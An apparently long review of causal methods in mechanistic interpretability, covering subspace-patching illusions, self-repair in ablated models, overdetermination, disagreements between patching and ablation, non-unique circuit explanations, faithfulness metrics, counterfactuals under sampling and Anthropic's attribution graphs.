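Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which swapping a subspace can give exactly the predicted output by an unused route. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output using three neurons:

neurons = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

Neuron 3 carries the signal from the input to the output. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

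Suppose a researcher takes an input of 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swaps the direction that points equally along neurons 1 and 2:

1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along the chosen direction, the two differ by 4/√2, entirely because of neuron 1.
3. The swap adds this difference along the same direction, which raises neurons 1 and 2 by 2 each. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1).
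4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output.

The swap looks completely successful, even though neuron 3 still holds the old value of 1. Because the disconnected neuron differed between the two inputs, the swap changed the dormant neuron, which then changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task passes on which of the two names came first. Wang and colleagues had found that the feed-forward network in layer 8 played no significant role in this, but Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction there that encodes the name order. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the activation space of that network's 3,072 neurons have no effect on later parts of the model. For comparison, they also searched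 the residual stream just after layer 8.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the logits of the two names. A figure above 100 per cent means the average preference reversed.

| What the researchers swapped | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
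| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects. Every part of the stream can affect something later, so "disconnected" there means only that the part does not directly affect where the three name mover heads attend. Among the feed-forward neurons, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the original answer. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction with an effect above 46.7 per cent after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers.

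They found a more pronounced version in a larger GPT-2 model. Swapping one direction could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole activation. They also showed that ROME, the fact-editing method, changes a feed-forward network's weights in a way that is roughly equivalent to changing activations along one such direction. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them.

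Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the Stanford researchers who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even neuron 3 in the small network fails it. Neuron 3's direction is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

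The figure of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. When Makelov and colleagues restore it to a length of 1, the output is 5. The illusory direction gives similar outputs, 2.6 at the reduced length and 5 at full length, so neither version of the test separates the good direction from the illusory one in this network.

There is a deeper reason for this. Let p be the coordinate along the illusory direction and q the coordinate at right angles to it, in the plane of neurons 1 and 2. The network's rule can be rewritten as:

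output = √2 × p − √2 × q + neuron 3

For every natural input, p equals q, so their effects cancel. Changing p alone is a surgical intervention, and p is a cause of the output by Woodward's definition. The network can be described as having either one dormant neuron or two active variables that always cancel, depending on the choice of variables. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network and call its labels artificial. They find the description with two cancelling variables implausible for real models, because nearly every feed-forward network between two communicating components would then have to contain a perfectly cancelling pair.

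Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on language models. The swap among GPT-2's feed-forward neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would have counted as finding nothing. They point out that the gap between two logits can halve without changing the answer, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only carry over the source's answer.

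Despite the dispute, both groups found the information in the same place. In their search, Wu and colleagues scored about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent among the feed-forward neurons. Swapping the whole activation is probably the most useful check, because it inserts a combination of values that the component really produces. If swapping part of a component's activation has a large effect and swapping all of it has none, the partial effect probably depends on a combination of values that the component doesn't normally produce.

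This makes the Alpaca result more credible, because that experiment swapped subspaces of the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the stream, so no earlier component can send information around the swap at that position. When the swap was made among the feed-forward neurons, the real signal about the names bypassed them through the stream, and the swap created a second signal.

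### Later parts that make up for a loss

Even a natural replacement value can mislead if later components respond to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's attention or feed-forward output at a time, at the final token, with values from 15 other prompts. They compared each component's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-scoring answer with its total effect, which includes the responses of later components.

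For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although it should be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for instance, those in layer 20 began to contribute much more. Late feed-forward networks, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, also pushed it down less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer predicted 92 per cent of the variation in the response.

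Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the developers of this model had not used dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour models that still work when a component fails, but they did not test this.

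Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual attention heads on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a million tokens and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

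Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and erratic. When a head was removed, the rest of the model could compensate almost fully on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, with no other component after them to respond. The cause was a routine step called layer normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the formula for such a head is:

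change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 per cent of self-repair.

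Self-repair does not make an ablation less surgical, because the components that respond to it are on the path from the target to the outcome. The total effect of 0.2 in Rushing and Nanda's example correctly measures how removing the head changes the model's output, but such a small effect does not show that the head contributed little to the original answer.

Geneticists deal with a backup gene by holding it inactive, and researchers can similarly freeze a model's later components at their original values, which gives the direct effect, 0.5. However, the backup in a model is often spread over many components and includes the normalisation step, so researchers may have to freeze everything downstream. This also removes any genuine influence the head has through later layers, and it puts the model in an unnatural state, in which a head is missing and nothing after it has responded. Guarding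 against self-repair therefore increases the risk of testing the model in unnatural states, so researchers should report the effect both with and without freezing.

### When either of two causes is enough

A backup switches on only when the main cause fails, but two causes can also be active at once. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one throw at a time would find that neither mattered, because the other rock would still break the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and leaves nothing for Billy's to break, they call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

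Overdetermination could easily arise in a network, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs only one of two others. Researchers can detect preemption by ablating the components they have already found and looking for others that take over, but ablating single components would not reveal an overdetermined cause. They would have to test combinations, and the 144 attention heads in the small GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

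Interventionism can handle this case in principle, because Woodward's definition of a direct cause lets the investigator choose the values at which to hold the other variables. With Billy's throw held at "no throw", changing Suzy's throw changes the outcome. The definition therefore identifies both causes, and the failure comes from removing only one component at a time, which takes less work. For practical purposes, Mueller advises testing whether components are sufficient for the behaviour as well as whether they are necessary.

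It is unclear how common overdetermination is in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that components with the same effect usually add to one another, so each makes a measurable difference. Even then, counting only changed answers can miss what each component contributes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the information about name order in one head of layer 8 at a time, the model's answer never changed. Swapping it in the two most important heads together changed the answer in less than 20 per cent of cases, and reaching the full effect required swapping it in nearly all the heads.

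### Links that do not form a chain

Mueller's other concern is that the last step in a causal chain may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before it. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. The boulder both created the danger and prompted the escape, and the two effects cancelled. An early component of a language model can likewise change a later one strongly and still leave the answer unchanged, because it also acts by another route that cancels the effect.

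The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern shows that when B depends on A and C depends on B, C is guaranteed to depend on A if two conditions hold: A can bring about every possible value of B, and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads often meet these conditions, because each receives input from many others and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream is a better candidate for a part that every path passes through, but it is too large and mixes too much information to be interpreted easily.

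Researchers therefore have to choose which effects to measure. If they require every component in a circuit to affect the final answer, they can miss the steps that produced an important intermediate result. Mueller found an example in how a 70-million-parameter model continues numbered lists. An existing circuit for this behaviour included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained where the feature came from. Mueller applied the same method with that feature as the outcome instead of the model's answer, and found a chain from features for individual numbers in the first layer, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

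Keeping every such local link could fill the diagram with quirks of the sample and make it unreadable. Mueller's search, for example, also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the particular texts sampled.

It may still be possible to trace causal chains, but testing each link separately is not enough. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-2 by measuring each link's effect on the final logits. A diagram that records only local influences needs this further test before anyone can say an early feature caused the answer.

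### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two ways of measuring a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities, even in a simple model without any self-repair. In this model, each component adds a contribution to a score, and the sign of the score determines the decision. Patching copies a component's contribution from a donor input to a receiver input, while ablation deletes it:

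effect of patching = contribution on donor − contribution on receiver

effect of ablation = −(contribution on receiver)

The effect of patching a component therefore depends on how much its value differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its value on one of them. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. The table shows an example with two components, where a positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no".

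| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Receiver | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Receiver, component 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Receiver, component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Patching either component reverses the decision, while ablating either one does not. A researcher could therefore conclude from patching alone that each component is decisive, or from ablation alone that each is dispensable. Both experiments are surgical and both conclusions are correct, because patching tests the effect of giving a component its donor value, while ablation tests the effect of removing its contribution. An ablation that substitutes a value from another text also measures a contrast, with that text as the donor.

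Khemais found a similar disagreement in small transformers trained to look up values in a list. One marker meant that the model should look up the token as given, and another meant that it should decode the token first. In one of these models, patching the first layer's feed-forward network changed the answer 85 per cent of the time, but removing the corresponding directions from its weights still left 57 per cent of the answers correct.

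The theorem assumes that deleting one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. In a real transformer, ablating a head also changes the input to the feed-forward network in the same layer. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 combinations of ablated components. The larger the interaction, the less often the simple model predicted the real network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 combinations suggested a threshold below which the simple model could be trusted, but it did not hold when Khemais tested the rest.

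When Khemais ablated a single attention head in one model, the model decoded tokens that needed no decoding on 93 per cent of the relevant inputs, but still correctly decoded the tokens that needed it. When Khemais also ablated the feed-forward network in the same layer, the model handled the first kind of token correctly again but failed to decode the second kind on 97.7 per cent of the relevant inputs. Adding up the effects of separate ablations could not have predicted this result. In the study of gender bias in GPT-2, by contrast, the attention heads acted mostly independently. Whether a model can be studied one part at a time therefore depends on the behaviour and the components, and researchers can find out only by changing several parts together.

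## Whether experiments single out one causal account

Even if every intervention changes only its target and leaves the model in a natural state, more than one explanation may pass all the tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if the tests rule out all others. If they don't, it is unclear whether a researcher has traced the cause of a behaviour or found one of many explanations that fit the results.

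### Searching a small network completely

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large language model, so Maxime Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true. Simpler logical steps can produce this result in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which way the network used, and where.

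They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and kept those that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found 85 such circuits, each with about 536 acceptable readings on average.

They started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps, accepting only those with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They tested only two algorithms. Both passed, and they found a total of 159 different ways to place the two in the network.

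An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two readings. Its inputs A and B are each 0 or 1, and its output counts as true if it is above 0.5:

neuron 1 = A + B

neuron 2 = A + B − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

output = 3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

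Neurons 1 and 2 can be read in two ways that both match every row of the table. On the first reading, neuron 1 is "A or B", because it is above 0 whenever either input is 1, and neuron 2 is "A and B", because it reaches 1.5 only when both are. On the second, neuron 1 is "A and B", because it reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and neuron 2 is "A or B", because it is above 0 whenever either is. On both readings, the output is true when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.

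An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. If the second row is the base and the first row is the source, copying neuron 1 from the source changes it from 1 to 0 in the base. The output becomes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as false. The first reading predicts this, because "A or B" has become false. The second predicts no change, because "A and B" was false in both runs. Interventions can therefore eliminate an account that fits all of a network's normal behaviour. In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, however, all 159 placements had already passed this kind of test, so it did not single one out.

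As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from the algorithm. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one acceptable placement. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

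These counts overstate the conflict, because they count as incompatible any two accounts that place the same algorithm in different neurons. Both accounts would be right if the network computed a value in one layer and copied it to the next. Similarly, a circuit may work after everything else has been deleted, but the intact network may not rely on it. It is more worrying that two different algorithms passed the tests.

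It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Apart from some added noise, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few ways to tell accounts apart. A language model accepts far more inputs, but it also has far more neurons in which to find a match. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think anyone who believes it does should explain why.

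### Alignments that fit any network

Causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm, depends on an alignment that translates between the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

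1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that in practice language models can produce all their possible outputs.

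Alpaca's price task shows roughly why the theorem is true. Because every prompt leaves different activations, an alignment can work like a lookup table. It maps each prompt's activations to two values, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one that identifies the prompt. A swap that changes the first value but keeps the second creates a combination that no real prompt produces. The alignment can therefore translate this combination back into any unused activations, and the third assumption guarantees that some activations give the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap always succeeds, but only because the alignment itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

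Sutter and colleagues then showed that such alignments can be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording the order of the names. A flexible non-linear alignment scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, could be aligned with the algorithm even though they never learned the task.

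In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the most complex alignment scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can already solve the task.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear alignments, such as the rotations used with Alpaca. These came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not apply to linear alignments. But the restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. With a simple alignment, researchers may therefore miss a variable that the model uses, and with a complex one they may attribute to the model a variable that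 it does not use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Even the linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves.

Testing alignments on new kinds of input partly solves this problem. The non-linear alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, as a lookup table would. The Alpaca alignments, however, still worked on new price ranges. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample and apply it elsewhere. It is therefore a strong objection to accounts supported only by a high score, but a weaker one to accounts that also predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

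### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers who study circuits do not need an alignment of this kind, but their scores depend on other choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit of 26 attention heads that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that it kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues found that several reasonable changes to the test gave very different figures:

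- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score. With ablation only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100 per cent, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Using activations from another text, instead of an average over many texts, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, also lowered it.

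Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit gap by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100 per cent. Scoring each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Scoring each sentence first gave substantially higher scores for their circuit, and also showed that the circuit matched the model poorly on many individual sentences.

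Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer to show why no single score is correct. Its builders compiled it from a known program instead of training it, so its workings were known. At each position in a text, it calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing this information with zero breaks the calculation, but replacing it with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under the first kind of ablation.

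Miller and colleagues found that three automatic methods recovered this model's circuit perfectly when the methods and the circuit were based on the same type of ablation. They had adapted two of the methods to work on connections. Earlier researchers had concluded that the three methods failed, but they had tested methods that used values from other texts against the circuit that zero ablation requires. The two circuits are compatible explanations because they describe the effects of different interventions. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

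Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns this requirement into a statistical method. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions a claim covers, and how often each should occur. The score is then an average over both:

score = average of Y(X, I)

Here X is an input drawn from the stated distribution of inputs, I is an intervention drawn from the stated distribution of interventions, and Y is a result between 0 and 1. A sample of runs gives an estimate of this average, together with a margin of error. In the simplest version, the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance:

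runs needed = ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

For a margin of error ε of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance δ of being wrong, this gives 738 runs. The formula does not hold if researchers watch the results and stop when they look good, so Asiaee also provides intervals that stay valid however often they check. Researchers can concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results to match the original distribution.

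One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the stated interventions matter. It compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each of these 256 neurons had a 10 per cent chance that its value would be replaced with its value from another image, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

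The method makes a score more trustworthy, but it does not identify a unique explanation. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the task with the names. Each restored between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the behaviour on average, and all met the 95 per cent standard with statistical confidence. The method also counts any score above 100 per cent as 100, so it would hide the overshoot that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee acknowledges that the guarantees cover how accurately a score is estimated, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

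### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, and an answer at one level does not in general settle questions at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? |
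| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse? |

The difference between the last two levels is easy to miss. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 per 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 50 answers into refusals and 30 refusals into answers. The average effect is the same, but the explanation of any particular response could be very different.

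Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often make claims that require a higher level of evidence than they have. For example, someone might find that a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, and write that the layer "computes" refusal. Or someone might show that patching a set of heads changes the output, and call those heads "the" mechanism, although other heads might do the same job.

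Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. They rated the level of causal claim that each method could support and the level that the wording implied, and concluded that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They had to infer the second level from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", because few papers state exactly what causal quantity they are measuring. A researcher may use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can recover the information, so the survey is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false claims. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's immature vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

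Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper with the same short title, make the related complaint that "Validation is not identification". They argue that a good faithfulness score shows what happened when researchers intervened, but a causal conclusion also requires assumptions about why it happened. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the subspace illusion shows that this assumption can fail.

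Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five treated a score as causal support without distinguishing the two. Lin and Liu recommend a practice from economics, in which researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption were false.

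The recommendation is sensible, but the audit is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and only one person classified them. They also had two people classify 30 papers, and again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. But these two people saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

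A paper may also test an assumption without devoting a section to it. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that their circuit included every causal pathway. But Wang and colleagues did test whether the circuit was complete, and reported sets of heads for which the circuit failed the test.

### Which counterfactuals remain out of reach

Joshi and colleagues also claim that counterfactuals about language models are "largely unverifiable" without carefully controlled data. This is true of counterfactuals about patients in a drug trial, but researchers can rerun a model on the same text. They can check a counterfactual for a prompt the model answered by changing one activation, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the model now refuses.

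This also resolves the example with 100 prompts, because the researcher can run each prompt with and without the intervention and count how many responses changed in each direction. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual requires a structural model, which specifies what stays fixed and what may change. For individual activations, the network's own program is such a model. In their refusal example, they accept that an intervention can establish what would have happened on one prompt, so the disagreement is mainly about how many interesting counterfactuals can be established this way.

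Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous?" does not specify what change to make to the model's activations. Many different changes could count as recognising the danger, and they might lead to different responses. Researchers can't always find the right change by collecting more examples. If any two texts in their data that differ in sentiment also differ in topic, they can't tell from the data which part of an activation represents sentiment and which represents topic.

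Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of features, have a version of this problem. An autoencoder might find one feature for speech and another for music, but two features that each blend speech and music could reconstruct the activations equally well, as long as a later step undid the blending. Training favours combinations with few active features, which rules out many blends, but Joshi and colleagues argue that this does not guarantee a unique set of features. They recommend using data in which the concepts vary in enough different ways to distinguish them.

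Claims about new inputs are hard to confirm for a more ordinary reason. Researchers can test any prompt they think of, but not every prompt that users will write, so they lack evidence about how far a result generalises. Establishing a counterfactual for one harmful request does not show that the same change would work on the next one.

Sampled text raises a different problem, because the program that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so trying a different prompt shows what the model would have written in reply to it. Beckers (2025) shows in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that, at higher temperatures, what the model would have written depends on how one represents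 the randomness.

Imagine two programs that each answer "yes" half the time to prompt 1 and half the time to prompt 2. Both draw a random number between 0 and 1:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | "Yes" if the number is below 0.5 | "Yes" if the number is below 0.5 |
| Program B | "Yes" if the number is below 0.5 | "Yes" if the number is 0.5 or above |

When the number is 0.3, both programs answer "yes" to prompt 1. If they had been given prompt 2 instead, with the same number, program A would have answered "yes" and program B "no". Nobody could tell the two programs apart from a record of their answers to separate prompts, because both give each answer half the time.

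Beckers proposes treating each choice of token as truly random. There is then no hidden number to hold fixed, and the counterfactual answer is "yes" with probability one half. Anyone with access to the model can estimate such probabilities by running the new prompt many times. Other researchers have instead developed a method that reuses the original randomness in a way that tends to keep the new output close to the old one. Beckers considers this method useful for comparing models with fewer samples but unsuitable for explanation, because people seeking explanations often want to find small changes to a prompt that produce a very different output.

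Recording the random numbers would give the counterfactual a definite answer, but perhaps not an interesting one, because the answer could depend on a detail that has nothing to do with how the model processes language. In a common sampling method that Beckers describes, the program adds up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order and selects the token at which the total passes the random number. If a programmer changed the order, every token would keep its probability, but the same random number could select a different token.

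Random sampling has a limited effect on causal tracing because researchers usually trace causes to the logits, which the model calculates before a token is sampled. Someone can ask why "Paris" had a probability of 0.9 without asking why the program picked it. The problem is more serious for long outputs, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers can hold the text so far fixed and explain the next set of probabilities, but an explanation of the whole text would also have to include the random choices.

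### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring a single explanation. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control a model, several may work equally well. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The alternative is to find stricter criteria for choosing among explanations. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

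Woodward's standard does not require a unique account either. It requires correct answers to what-if questions, and two different accounts can both give them, as the two boundary algorithms largely did for Alpaca. If two circuits in a model work in parallel, both can cause the answer, and a complete account would include both. If two accounts disagree about the result of an intervention, at most one is right, and researchers can test them by carrying out the intervention. So having several accounts does not show that nobody has traced a causal chain. At the level of individual activations, the network's arithmetic determines what any change would do, and the ambiguity arises when people summarise these facts with fewer variables.

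But an explanation must at least be able to fail. The unrestricted alignments matched an algorithm to models that had learned nothing, so their perfect scores did not show what training had produced. An account of a trained model is more convincing if the same method fails on an untrained model and if the account predicts the results of interventions on new kinds of input.

Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to show that a model did not use something. Researchers can show that a loan decision depended on the applicant's income by finding one route from the income to the decision, but to show that it did not depend on ethnicity, they have to rule out every route, including any they have not thought of. Finding a circuit that explains the decision without ethnicity is not enough, because another circuit might also have contributed. A better test is to change the ethnicity in the application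 and compare the outputs. This covers all the routes from that entry, although it would miss routes whose effects cancelled out, or a clue to ethnicity, such as a postcode, that the researchers left unchanged.

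## Whether tracing works on models of present size

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the best-known circuit was found in the smallest GPT-2 model. Grimsley and colleagues thought that models with hundreds of millions of parameters were already too complex to trace. The largest models have since grown more than a thousandfold, so methods that work on GPT-2 might fail on the models people now use.

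In an early test at Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and similar tools still worked at that size, and led them to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that produced the letter. It was harder to work out what the heads responded to. Some seemed to track an answer's place in the list (first, second and so on), but when the answers were labelled at random instead of A to D, place explained only part of what the heads did.

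### How an attribution graph is made

The most ambitious attempt to trace a commercial model came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. The graph uses features learned by a second network because neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

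This second network is a transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer, and stays at zero unless a weighted sum of that input passes a threshold. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, an active feature can contribute to the imitated output of its own layer and of every later one. For example:

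imitated output of layer 3 = contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3

Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

loss = squared error of the imitation + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time, which tends to give each one a recognisable meaning. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at any one token.

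The researchers then replaced the feed-forward networks with the transcoder to make a replacement model. They tested one made from an 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time.

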